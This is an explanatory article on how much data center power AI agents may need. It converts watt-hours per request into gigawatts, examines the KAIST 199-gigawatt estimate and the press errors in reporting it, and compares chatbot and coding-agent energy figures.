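# How much data center power AI agents need: from watt-hours per request to gigawatts

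## Energy, power and the basic conversion

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Given one instruction, the model plans a step, uses a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. An ordinary chatbot answers with a single run of the model. Every run uses electricity, so a request to an agent usually uses far more than a chatbot reply. The companies and grid operators that have to supply the power want to know how much more they will need if agents become as common as chatbots or web search.

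The best-known estimate comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025), by a team at KAIST, a South Korean university. The paper estimates that agents would need about 1 gigawatt to handle 71.4 million requests a day and 199 gigawatts to handle 13.7 billion. The lower request count assumes one request from each of ChatGPT's daily users, using a low count of those users, and the higher is the team's figure for Google Search. Both results come from one multiplication and one division, which anyone can redo with other inputs.

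### Watts, watt-hours and capacity

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit is the watt (W). A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. For example, a 40-watt light bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 Wh, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a thousand kilowatts a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts a gigawatt (GW). Watt-hours take the same prefixes, and a thousand gigawatt-hours (GWh) make a terawatt-hour (TWh).

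The energy used by a single request to a language model can be measured in watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, as much as a 40-watt bulb uses in 54 seconds. A data center, the building that houses the servers, runs day and night, so the useful measure for it is power. Its average power over a period is the energy it uses divided by the length of the period. A site that uses 24 GWh in a day has an average power of 1 GW, even if its draw rises and falls during the day.

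A data center's capacity is the most power it is designed to draw, which is always higher than its average draw. People tend to describe data centers by capacity, which makes it easy to confuse the two. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers use only about half of the grid connection they request, because operators build in backup equipment and room for maintenance, but it notes that this ratio is poorly documented. It forecasts that American data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW, and translates this into 148 GW of grid connections. For the very largest sites, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects average use of 50% to 80% of capacity. At those ratios, an average demand of 1 GW requires 1.25 to 2 GW of capacity.

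Smith and colleagues explain that the industry also uses the word in two ways. It can refer to the computing equipment that a building can supply with power, or to the whole grid connection, which includes cooling and a safety margin. Epoch AI, a research institute, warns that a chip's rated power is a maximum, so estimates that add up the ratings of chips sold give the power they would draw if every chip ran at full power at once.

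### One model call against many

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model call is one input to the model and the output it returns. An ordinary chatbot reply takes one call, and Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) use "query" in this sense in their Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. Kim and colleagues use the same word for a complete agent request with all its calls, so "watt-hours per query" can mean different quantities in the two papers. The main unit here is the user request, which is one instruction from a person and all the work it sets off.

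Each call has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel. In decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. An output token therefore takes much more processing time than an input token. When Kim and colleagues ran single requests on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, decoding took 74.1% of the chip's time and prefill 4.7%. The chip was idle the rest of the time, largely because it was waiting for tools.

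Decoding one call at a time also wastes most of a chip's computing capacity. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token, but one fetch can serve many calls. Operators therefore run many users' calls together, a practice called batching, which divides the energy among them. A laboratory test that runs one call alone attributes all of the machine's energy to that call.

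An agent calls the model, runs the tool specified in the model's output, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. In the KAIST tests, agents with tools made 9.2 times as many calls on average as a method that needs only one. The design with the most calls, which explores several lines of reasoning in a tree, averaged 71 per request. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), a comparison of agents with single calls, follows one task step by step and finds that no call used an unusual amount of energy; the agent used more energy because it made more calls.

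The inputs also get longer as the agent works, since each call carries the history of the earlier ones. On a question-answering test, Kim and colleagues saw inputs grow from around 1,000 tokens to three or four times that. The total number of input tokens therefore rises faster than the number of calls. If an agent starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 300 at every step, its tenth call has an input of 3,700 tokens. The ten inputs total 23,500 tokens, compared with 10,000 if the input had stayed the same length. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports this faster-than-linear growth in coding agents.

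*TokenCast* (2026), a study of forecasting agents' token use, describes an agent that had to answer a multiple-choice question about some long documents and save the answer to a file. The agent had the answer after its first call, which read 129,714 tokens. But the save failed because a file of that name already existed, and the agent needed five more calls to fix this. Each of these calls read about 130,000 tokens again and wrote between 128 and 350. In total, the agent used 787,465 tokens to produce one short answer, and 99.7% of them were input.

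Servers store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and reuse them instead of processing all that text again. This reuse is called a cache read. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) followed one engineer's use of the coding agent Claude Code for ten weeks and found that cache reads made up 94.8% of all tokens, about 260 for every token the model wrote. A cache read takes less energy than processing the text again, but it still takes some, because the model consults the stored results for every new token. For a typical call, with some 153,000 cached tokens and 389 written ones, the paper calculates that the cache reads used 3.7 Wh of chip energy and that processing the same text afresh would have added another 9.3 Wh. Both figures come from an energy model that nobody has checked against a meter for inputs this long, so the saving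 itself is more certain than its size.

### The conversion

Suppose that people send N requests a day and that each uses E watt-hours. Together they use E × N watt-hours a day. A day has 24 hours, and energy divided by time is power, so:

average power in watts = watt-hours per request × requests per day ÷ 24

A billion requests a day at 1 Wh each use 1 GWh a day, and dividing by 24 hours gives an average draw of about 42 MW. At the same volume, 24 Wh per request is 1 GW. Kim and colleagues use this formula, and Bahi (2026) applies it to people instead of requests in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy figures. Every 24 Wh per person per day, across a billion people, is an average draw of 1 GW, about the output of a large power reactor, or 8.76 TWh over a year.

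The formula needs no term for how long a request takes, even for agents that work for half an hour, because duration affects power only by changing the energy of each request. For example, if a billion requests a day use 24 Wh each, and each runs for 6 minutes at 240 watts, about 4.2 million are running at any moment and together they draw 1 GW. If they run for 12 minutes at 120 watts instead, twice as many overlap, but each draws half as much, so the total is still 1 GW. Duration does affect how many servers an operator has to buy.

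E must be the mean, but many published figures are medians. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh for a chatbot query, and 0.73 GWh a day for a billion queries. The daily total includes their fleet factor of 1.31, which accounts for uneven demand over the day, networking and spare servers. With the same factor, a billion queries at the median would use only 0.41 GWh. The 0.73 GWh total implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh, which is higher than the median because a minority of long answers uses a large share of the energy. Agent requests vary at least as much, so using a median for E will tend to give too low a result.

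The result also covers only what the energy figure E covers. Bahi distinguishes five things that such a figure may include: the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle reserve machines, the building's overhead, and the manufacture of the hardware. The standard measure of the building's overhead, mostly cooling and losses in power conversion, is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports a PUE of 1.09 across its large data centers, so 100 MW of computing there draws 109 MW in total. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average higher, at 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight.

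The formula also gives the energy per request at which demand reaches 1 GW, which is 24 GWh divided by the number of requests a day.

| Requests per day | Roughly equal to | Average power for each Wh per request | Energy per request at which demand reaches 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4 million | one request from each daily ChatGPT user, on a low count | 3.0 MW | 336 Wh |
| 1 billion | a round number | 42 MW | 24 Wh |
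| 2.5 billion | ChatGPT queries in July 2025 | 104 MW | 9.6 Wh |
| 13.7 billion | Google searches | 571 MW | 1.75 Wh |

Kim and colleagues use a lower threshold than the first row, writing that tens of millions of requests a day become "gigawatt-scale" above roughly 100 Wh each. But 71.4 million requests a day at 100 Wh each average 298 MW, so "gigawatt-scale" is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

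Bahi's reference values show why the thresholds matter for agents in particular. A short chat answer, at 0.34 Wh, stays below 1 GW at every volume in the table, Google's included. A task for a coding agent, at 150 Wh, stays below it only in the first row, and at 2.5 billion requests a day it overshoots the threshold more than fifteenfold. Between those two energy figures and the top and bottom rows of the table, almost any headline is available to someone who picks the inputs to suit, which is why each of them needs its own justification. In the order in which the calculation needs them, the choices are:

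1. The energy of one agent request. This depends on the model, the design of the agent and the difficulty of the task, and on whether the figure is a mean.
2. The adjustment from a test to a working data center. Batching brings the figure down; the rest of the server, the PUE and the fleet factor push it up.
3. The number of requests per day, and how many of them really go to an agent when a chatbot reply would do.
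4. The yardstick. Announced data centers usually come with a capacity and national electricity demand with an average or a yearly total, and the estimate has to be in the same terms before anyone sets it beside them.
5. The year. Energy per request and the number of requests are both changing, and an estimate for a future date has to assume something about each.

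## The KAIST estimate of 1 gigawatt today and 199 gigawatts at search scale

Kim and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025, revised it in January 2026 and presented it in February at HPCA, a computer architecture conference. The Korean press covered it that July, when KAIST announced the results.

Most of the paper is about how agents behave on a server. The team tested five designs on up to four kinds of task (answering questions, shopping on a simulated website, mathematics and programming) and recorded the number of model calls, waiting time, memory use and accuracy. The gigawatt figures are based on only two of the designs, one kind of task, and two sizes of the same model.

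### The experiment

Both agents extend a simpler one, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer. Reflexion adds retries. After each attempt, the model writes a short criticism of it, for example that the model looked up the wrong person, and the next attempt starts with that criticism in its input. The attempts run one after another, up to a limit the operator sets.

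LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) keeps several attempts open at once. From each point it generates several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the most promising, so the attempts branch like a tree. Programs that play board games such as Go use the same method, Monte Carlo tree search. Because the branches do not depend on each other, their model calls can run at the same time. The original LATS code ran them one by one, but Kim and colleagues rewrote it to run them in parallel, which changes both the energy figures and the waiting time.

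The agents answered questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They could search Wikipedia and look up keywords in it, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The team tried each setting on 50 sample questions.

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B) and with 70 billion (70B). The 8B model ran on a single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and the 70B model ran on eight. The measurements include the energy saved by cache reads, but not any savings from batching different users' requests. For each combination of agent and model, the team tried several limits on retries or branches and took the energy figure from the setting with the highest accuracy.

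As a baseline, the team measured ordinary single-turn replies to messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

### Energy, accuracy and time

The results below, from Kim and colleagues, are averages per request and include only the energy used by the GPUs. The last column compares each agent with a chat reply from the same model.

| Model | Method | Correct answers | Time per request | GPU energy per request | Multiple of a chat reply |
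|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one chip | Chat reply | not applicable | 4.23 s | 0.32 Wh | 1 |
| 8B, one chip | Reflexion | 38% | 649.34 s | 41.53 Wh | 130.9 |
| 8B, one chip | LATS | 80% | 380.90 s | 22.76 Wh | 71.7 |
| 70B, eight chips | Chat reply | not applicable | 6.40 s | 2.55 Wh | 1 |
| 70B, eight chips | Reflexion | 67% | 720.00 s | 348.41 Wh | 136.5 |
| 70B, eight chips | LATS | 82% | 305.67 s | 158.48 Wh | 62.1 |

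Both headline results are based on the 348.41 Wh that Reflexion used per request on the 70B model. Over 720 seconds, that is an average of 1,742 watts, or 218 watts for each of the eight chips. The average was between 179 and 272 watts per chip in every row of the table, so the energy of a request in these tests depended almost entirely on how many chips it occupied and for how long. Reflexion on the 70B model used the most energy because it occupied eight chips for 12 minutes.

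The chips were idle for part of that time. A call to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds on average, and the agent could not continue until the result came back. On HotpotQA and the mathematics test, the team found that a chip could be idle for up to 54.5% of a run. An idle chip still draws some power, and with only one request on the machine, all of that power counts toward that request.

Reflexion was also less accurate than LATS. On the 70B model, it used 2.2 times as much energy as LATS and got 67% of the questions right, compared with 82% for LATS. On the 8B model, it used 1.8 times as much energy and got 38% right, compared with 80%. LATS on the 8B model was more accurate than Reflexion on the 70B model and used about a fifteenth of the energy. Per correct answer, Reflexion on the 70B model used 520 Wh, while LATS on the 8B model used 28 Wh.

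Reflexion probably used more energy than LATS partly because its answers were worse. A question it solves early takes little energy, but one it keeps getting wrong can use up every retry. Reflexion also makes its calls one after another, while LATS can run several branches together and so gets some of the benefit of batching from a single request. On a busy server, calls from other users would fill the gaps that Reflexion leaves, so its disadvantage would probably shrink.

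The energy differences are large enough to be convincing, but the accuracy scores come from only 50 questions. Each question is worth two percentage points, so LATS's scores on the 8B and 70B models differ by a single question. (67% of 50 is not a whole number, so that score probably averages more than one run.) If we treat the two agents' scores as independent samples, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 17 points. The 42-point gap on the 8B model is far outside that margin, while the 15-point gap on the 70B model is just inside it.

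Reflexion may also do better with other models. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents*, Simhadri compared several ways of improving ReAct-style agents with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using larger samples that included 500 HotpotQA questions in each of three runs. Reflexion was the most accurate on tool-heavy benchmarks. This suggests that a score of 38% reflects the 8B model as much as the method. It does not rank Reflexion against tree search, because the alternatives were repeated sampling and the revision of finished answers.

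The multiple of 136.5, the headline figure in much of the press coverage, has a different weakness because it compares an agent answering hard research questions with a chatbot answering whatever people asked ChatGPT. 박 (2026), in the ZDNet Korea article *AI 에이전트, 하루 199GWh 전기사용 예상…미국 반나절 소비 규모*, quotes Choi Kiyoung, a former South Korean science minister and professor of electrical engineering. Choi considers the comparison hardly appropriate because people use agents partly for questions that a single reply cannot answer well. He adds that the result still shows how much more energy hard problems take with current technology.

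Chain-of-thought, one of the paper's five designs, would have been a fairer baseline. It makes a single model call in which the model reasons step by step, and the team also ran it on HotpotQA. Comparing the agent with this design would have separated the agent's energy use from the difficulty of the questions. The choice of baseline affects the multiple but not the gigawatt figures, which use the agent's own 348.41 Wh.

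### From watt-hours to gigawatts

Kim and colleagues convert every energy figure in the table to average power at two volumes of requests.

| Model | Method | Power at 71.4 million requests a day | Power at 13.7 billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Chat reply | 1.0 MW | 182.7 MW |
| 8B | Reflexion | 123.6 MW | 23.7 GW |
| 8B | LATS | 67.7 MW | 13.0 GW |
| 70B | Chat reply | 7.6 MW | 1.5 GW |
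| 70B | Reflexion | 1.0 GW | 198.9 GW |
| 70B | LATS | 471.5 MW | 90.5 GW |

The two headline entries are easy to recompute:

- 348.41 Wh × 71.4 million requests = 24.9 GWh a day. Divided by 24 hours, this is 1.04 GW.
- 348.41 Wh × 13.7 billion requests = 4,773 GWh a day. Divided by 24 hours, this is 198.9 GW.

The arithmetic is correct, and so are the other ten entries, allowing for rounding. The 199 GW figure is the 1 GW figure scaled to 192 times the volume, with no further measurement, so any error in the 348.41 Wh changes both by the same percentage.

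At the lower volume, KAIST estimates that the power required would rise from 7.6 MW to 1 GW if ChatGPT's daily users switched from ordinary questions to agents. This correctly describes two rows of the table, but the other rows give very different results. Serving the same users would take less than half a gigawatt with LATS on the 70B model and 68 MW with LATS on the 8B model.

At search-scale volume, replacing Reflexion with LATS on the 70B model cuts power demand from 199 GW to 90.5 GW. Running LATS on the 8B model instead cuts it further, to 13 GW. On the same questions, LATS on the 8B model scored 13 points higher than Reflexion on the 70B model. Changing the agent saves more power, about 108 GW compared with 77 GW for changing the model. But changing the model makes the larger proportional cut, reducing LATS's demand to a seventh, because the 8B model needed one chip instead of eight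 and took only a quarter longer.

Thirteen gigawatts is still a great deal of power. LATS on the 8B model used nine times as much energy as a chat reply from the 70B model, so the paper's broad finding that agents of this kind need far more electricity than chatbots still holds. But answering these questions with an agent does not require 199 GW, which is the figure for the most wasteful of the four combinations the team measured.

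Kim and colleagues conclude that a good search strategy can make up for some of the difference in model size, and their results support that for HotpotQA. Its questions have short answers that an agent can find in Wikipedia, and a tree search gives a weak model many chances to find them. The results don't show whether a smaller model could replace a larger one on other work.

### What the longest runs achieve

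Using the highest-accuracy settings raises the energy figures considerably, because the last few correct answers take by far the longest. Kim and colleagues show this by varying how many times Reflexion may retry. Going from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds per request raised accuracy by 4%. Starting from 56 seconds, the same gain took another 269.5 seconds, 31 times as much added time.

A four-point gain in a sample of 50 is two more correct answers. Assuming that these runs used the 8B model, the team's default, and drew the 230 watts that Reflexion averaged on it, the additional 269.5 seconds would use about 17 Wh per request. At 13.7 billion requests a day, that would require almost 10 GW of additional power.

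The settings in the energy table are even further along the curve, at 649 seconds for the 8B model and 720 seconds for the 70B. There, a single lucky answer can determine which setting counts as the most accurate, and therefore which energy figure appears in the table. A company paying for the electricity would probably accept a slightly lower score.

More computation can shorten the wait. When LATS explored 16 branches at each step instead of one, accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points and the average request finished 196.3 seconds sooner, because the agent found a good answer earlier. But more calls then run at once and compete for the chip's memory. Worked examples in the input also helped ReAct solve the questions in fewer steps, which more than made up for the longer input. Beyond a certain number, additional examples stopped helping and sometimes reduced accuracy.

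The team also varied the number of steps that ReAct could take. Accuracy and average time leveled off as the limit rose, but the slowest 5% of requests kept getting slower. A few questions used every step allowed and rarely ended in a correct answer. A sensible limit would cut off many of these runs with little loss of accuracy. Because power depends on the mean energy per request, removing the longest runs would reduce power by more than their share of requests.

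ReAct running alone on the 8B model took an average of 9.6 seconds per HotpotQA request. Even at 272 watts, the highest average draw per chip in the energy table, that is about 0.7 Wh per request, or 0.4 GW at search-scale volume. This is roughly one five-hundredth of the 199 GW estimate. ReAct is less accurate than LATS, so the two do not offer the same service, but it answers the same kind of question and is an agent by any ordinary definition, since it uses tools and makes several model calls.

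### Whether the estimate is conservative

Although their estimate leaves out batching, Kim and colleagues call it conservative because it assumes few users, counts only GPU energy, and uses a model that is small for a commercial service.

The assumption of 71.4 million users is cautious, since that is a low count even for ChatGPT alone. But it makes only the 1 GW figure cautious, because the 199 GW figure is based on Google Search's volume.

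The estimate covers only GPUs, which leaves out much of a data center's power demand. In an example from the paper's introduction, about 100,000 GPUs at Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, account for around 70 MW of the 150 MW total. If the same ratio held for the estimate, full demand would be slightly more than twice the published figure.

The argument from model size is harder to assess. In the team's tests, the 70B model used seven to eight times as much energy as the 8B model with the same agent, so a larger model on the same chips would presumably use even more. But KAIST describes 70 billion parameters as comparable to the scale of today's commercial services. If that is right, the model is not small, and one of the three reasons no longer holds. A better model might also need fewer attempts, and Reflexion uses so much energy mostly because of the number of attempts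 it makes.

Batching would lower the estimate, probably by more than the missing equipment would raise it. In the paper's experiment with simultaneous requests, batching let one chip complete about 25 times as many ReAct requests on HotpotQA. Reflexion and LATS may not gain as much, since LATS already runs some of its calls together, but even half that improvement would more than offset a factor of two for the rest of the data center. "Conservative" therefore describes the figure of 71.4 million requests much better than the figure of 348.41 Wh.

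The agents in the test also had no deadline. Commercial services usually set a target response time, and few people would wait twelve minutes for an answer to a factual question. Kim and colleagues write that they deliberately studied agents without such a limit to draw attention to how inefficient unrestricted reasoning is, and they leave agents with time limits to future work. Their figures show this inefficiency well, but for forecasting demand it would be more useful to know how much energy an agent uses when its operator has tuned it for both accuracy and cost.

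### Errors in the wording and in the press

The paper puts the gap between agents and single-turn replies at nearly three orders of magnitude, or a factor approaching 1,000, but the factors in its energy table run from 62 to 137, about two orders of magnitude. The table gives a factor of 1,000 only when the energy of Reflexion on the 70B model is divided by that of a chat reply on the 8B model. That comparison mixes the effect of the agent with the effect of a larger model running on eight times as many chips.

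A gap of nearly three orders of magnitude may well exist on other tasks. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzes eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code and estimates about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy of a median chat message. The estimate is based on token counts from one heavy user's long programming and data-analysis tasks, so it cannot replace a measurement on HotpotQA.

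The paper also uses "gigawatt-scale" loosely for requests of about 100 Wh. At 71.4 million requests a day, these would draw only 0.3 GW, and reaching 1 GW would take 240 million a day. The 100 Wh figure is plausible for a demanding agent, given Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh.

The press coverage of July 2026 added larger errors. Financial News' *A "smart" AI assistant turns out to be a power hog* (2026) gives the higher volume as 1.37 billion requests a day, a tenth of the true figure, but still reports 198.9 GW. At 1.37 billion requests a day, the result would be 19.9 GW. The printed numbers imply about 3,500 Wh per request.

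In ZDNet Korea, 박 gives the right number of requests but misreports 198.9 GW as 199 GWh a day, in both the headline and the text. That would be an average of 8.3 GW. The correct daily total is 4,773 GWh, 24 times as much. The mistake may come from KAIST's announcement, which gives the requirement as "198.9 GW per day". A gigawatt is already a rate, so "per day" is redundant, and readers could easily take the figure to be the energy used each day.

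Several reports also combine results from different tests. The announcement and the articles pair a response time up to 153.7 times longer than a chat reply with an energy use of 348.41 Wh, as if they came from the same test. The response time came from Reflexion on the 8B model, which used 41.53 Wh. The energy figure came from Reflexion on the 70B model, which took 112.6 times as long as a chat reply. *Advanced AI uses 136.5 times more electricity than standard chatbots*, which The Korea Times published with the help of generative AI, makes a similar error by reporting that the chips are idle more than half the time. The highest idle share the team recorded was 54.5%, and the average was about a fifth.

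The most consequential error is calling 348.41 Wh the average energy that an agent needs for a question or a complex request, as KAIST, Financial News, 박 and The Korea Times all do. The figure is an average only over the sample questions, for Reflexion on the 70B model, with the number of retries set for maximum accuracy and no other users on the machine. The other three combinations of agent and model in the same table average between 22.76 and 158.48 Wh.

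## Choosing an energy figure for one agent request

KAIST's 348 Wh comes from one agent design on an otherwise idle machine, so a forecast of everyday demand needs a different figure. Google and OpenAI have published energy figures, but only for chatbots. For agents, people use a chatbot figure, calculate the energy from how fast a server generates text, or multiply the token counts in an agent's logs by an assumed energy per token. The estimates range from a quarter of a watt-hour to several hundred, mostly because the methods include different work.

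### Company figures for chatbots

Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that year that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. Both figures deserve some weight because the companies, unlike outsiders, can measure their own servers.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh covers its whole fleet, including the idle machines it keeps ready. Many other estimates leave those machines out, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by Bistline and colleagues at the climate-software company Watershed. The figure is an average for one mid-ranking model, not quite a median in the usual sense. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and picks the one that serves the middle prompt. Couch (2026) quotes this method in *Electricity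 use of AI coding agents*. Prompts to the most demanding models could therefore use far more energy without changing the figure.

Altman gave much less detail. Oviedo and colleagues point out that he didn't specify the query length, hardware or mix of models, and that it is unclear whether his figure was measured or estimated. If by "average" he meant the mean, his figure is at least the right statistic for calculating total energy use.

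Neither company says how many tokens its typical prompt contains, but both figures describe ordinary chat, and an agent request is much larger. Couch found that the standing instructions and tool descriptions in the coding agent Claude Code came to almost 20,000 tokens. A single message triggered five or ten calls, each containing at least that many tokens.

Chat queries also account for very little of the electricity that data centers use. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) calculates that ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use now. It infers that most of the capacity AI companies plan to build must be for other work, such as training, video and agents. A chatbot figure is still right for requests that a model can answer in one call, and people will probably keep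 sending many of those even if agents become common.

### Estimating energy from server speed

Oviedo and colleagues calculate the energy of a query from the power a server draws and the number of tokens it writes per second:

energy per query in Wh = PUE × server power in kW × tokens written ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3.6

Dividing the tokens in a reply by the server's speed gives the seconds of server time that the reply takes up. Multiplying by kilowatts gives kilojoules, and a watt-hour is 3.6 kilojoules. The PUE adds the building's overhead. The speed counts the tokens written for every user in a batch, so each reply gets only its share of the energy. (The full formula also has a term for future efficiency gains, which equals 1 for present-day estimates.)

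For example, take Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, running on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The server can draw up to 10.2 kW, and Oviedo and colleagues assume that it typically draws 70% of that, or 7.14 kW. In one benchmark they collected, it wrote 3,662 tokens per second when each query had 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. With a PUE of 1.21, near the middle of their assumed range, one such reply takes:

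- 2,000 tokens ÷ 3,662 tokens per second = 0.546 seconds of server time
- 0.546 seconds × 7.14 kW = 3.90 kilojoules
- 3.90 ÷ 3.6 = 1.08 Wh for the server
- 1.08 × 1.21 = 1.3 Wh with the building's overhead

Another benchmark of the same model, with the same number of chips and text lengths, measured only 2,050 tokens per second. That speed gives 2.3 Wh, so the choice of benchmark alone changes the result by a factor of 1.8.

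Oviedo and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn reply lengths, power draws and PUEs. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, typical queries, with a median output of 300 tokens, used a median of 0.31 Wh, and the middle half used 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Long queries, with a median output of 5,000 tokens, used a median of 3.91 Wh, and the middle half used 2.15 to 7.05 Wh. The model also makes a large difference, with DeepSeek-R1 using a median of 10.6 Wh on long queries.

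The long-query figure is meant to represent long agent workflows and reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. For an agent that makes several calls, Oviedo and colleagues suggest adding up the output tokens from all of them. This works if the inputs are short, but their method leaves out the energy used by tool calls and by managing long inputs. They warn that an input of 100,000 tokens would use substantially more energy than the method predicts.

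In their own benchmark data, the same server's speed fell from 3,662 to 370 tokens per second when the input grew from 500 to 20,000 tokens. At the lower speed, a 2,000-token reply uses 13 Wh instead of 1.3 Wh. Ten such calls would use 130 Wh, although caching, which reuses stored results for the earlier text, would reduce that. The formula can therefore work for agents, but only with a speed measured at the input lengths the agent uses, and with caching turned on if the service has it.

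### Why a total needs the mean

Suppose nine queries use 0.3 Wh each and one uses 10 Wh, for a total of 12.7 Wh. Multiplying the mean, 1.27 Wh, by ten gives that total, but multiplying the median, 0.3 Wh, by ten gives only 3 Wh.

The same effect is larger in the Microsoft results, where the implied mean for a typical query, 0.56 Wh without the fleet factor, is 80% above the median. Part of the difference comes from reply lengths. Oviedo and colleagues assume an exponential distribution, in which most replies are short and a few are very long, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 433. The rest comes from differences between models and servers.

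If one query in ten is long, the estimated total for a billion queries rises from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh. Removing the fleet factor from the higher total gives a mean of 1.3 Wh per query. For the mean to be that high, the long queries must average about 8 Wh, twice their median of 3.91 Wh. The median of all queries would rise only slightly, because nine-tenths of them haven't changed.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated AI use at Australian universities and found an even wider gap. The simulated model calls used a median of 0.30 Wh and a mean of 0.80 Wh. General chat averaged 0.26 Wh per call, and difficult problem-solving averaged 5.5 Wh. The most demanding 10% of calls used 58% of the energy, and the top 1% used 23%.

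In the paper's 2026 scenario for a university with 20,000 students, staff and students send 17.2 million messages a year, which trigger 19.4 million model calls. Multiplying the median energy figure by the number of calls gives about 33% of the electricity used. Most customers can see only the number of messages, and multiplying the median by that gives 29%. The true total is therefore about 3.4 times this last estimate.

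In the 2030 scenario, which assumes heavy use of agents, 64.6 million messages trigger 140 million calls, and the underestimate grows to about fifteenfold. Multiplying the mean energy for the ordinary mix of calls by the total number of calls, including hidden ones, still captures only 39% of the electricity, because calls made by agents tend to have longer inputs. An estimate for agents should therefore use the mean for agent requests.

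These results come from a simulation, and Garland and Heneghan describe its mix of tasks as illustrative. The simulation also caps each call at 128,000 tokens, which coding agents regularly exceed, so it may understate how uneven their energy use is.

### Token logs from a working agent

Hausfather's article on Skeptical Science starts from an agent's recorded work. Claude Code saves a record of every model call on the user's computer, with the number of tokens of each type. Between May 31 and July 25, 2026, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to just over 14,000 calls, or about 12 per prompt. The calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, around 2.9 million per prompt and 230,000 per call.

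Cache reads made up 96% of the tokens, and output made up about 0.4%. The rest was mostly new input that the model had to process and store.

The logs contain no energy data, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published no energy figures per prompt or per token. Hausfather therefore used Watershed's energy factors for input and output tokens. He assumed that reading a token from cache uses 10% as much energy as processing a new input token, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. He estimated a total of about 170 kWh over the eight weeks, or 150 Wh per prompt.

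This figure is 600 times Google's figure for a chat prompt. In the logs, each prompt set off 12 calls, and each call used about 12 Wh, or 50 times as much as the chat prompt. Counting the 12 calls but assuming each used only as much energy as a chat prompt would give 3 Wh per prompt, which is far too low.

Hausfather tested the assumption about cache reads by varying it from 1% to 25%:

| Energy of a cache read, compared with new input | Total over eight weeks | Per prompt | Per million tokens |
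|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 kWh | 60 Wh | 22 Wh |
| 10% | 170 kWh | 150 Wh | 53 Wh |
| 25% | 330 kWh | 290 Wh | 103 Wh |

The three totals lie almost on a straight line. Each additional percentage point adds about 11 kWh, or 10 Wh per prompt, to the roughly 60 kWh used by everything else. At 10%, cache reads account for almost two-thirds of the energy, even though each one uses little. Extending the line to an agent that processes all of its text afresh at every call gives about 1,000 Wh per prompt, so an estimate that ignores caching would be nearly seven times too high.

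Prices are a weak guide to energy because they also reflect business strategy. The energy model by Vartziotis and colleagues provides a rough check. Its result for a typical call works out to 24 Wh per million cache reads, compared with about 35 Wh in Hausfather's central assumption. The figures are reasonably close, given that the lower one covers only the chips.

However, they differ greatly as percentages of the energy for new input. A cache read takes about 40% as much energy as new input in the Vartziotis model, because its figure for new input is much lower. Combining that 40% with Watershed's energy factors would raise Hausfather's result above 400 Wh per prompt. Anyone who borrows a percentage for cache reads should take the figure for new input from the same source.

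Mistakes in counting tokens can matter as much as the energy assumptions. Claude Code often writes several log lines for one call, and each line repeats the call's full token count. Adding up every line inflates the total by a factor of about 2.2, which would turn 150 Wh per prompt into 330 Wh. Hausfather avoided this by counting each message ID once. He also found that Claude had doubled an early estimate because the log files were stored twice, which he noticed only because the numbers seemed too high.

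Checking token counts against a bill is a good way to catch such errors. Couch, who also removed repeated entries from his logs, multiplied his token counts by Anthropic's prices and got $480.64 for a month, within a dollar of the figure from a usage-tracking tool. This confirms the token counts, but not the energy per token.

Hausfather compared Watershed's factors with two other published methods, and all of the results fell between 70 and 330 kWh. The agreement is only limited support for that range, because both of the other methods also assume about 10% for cache reads and infer energy from prices. If prices are a poor guide to energy use, all three methods could be wrong in the same direction.

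### Why published agent figures differ

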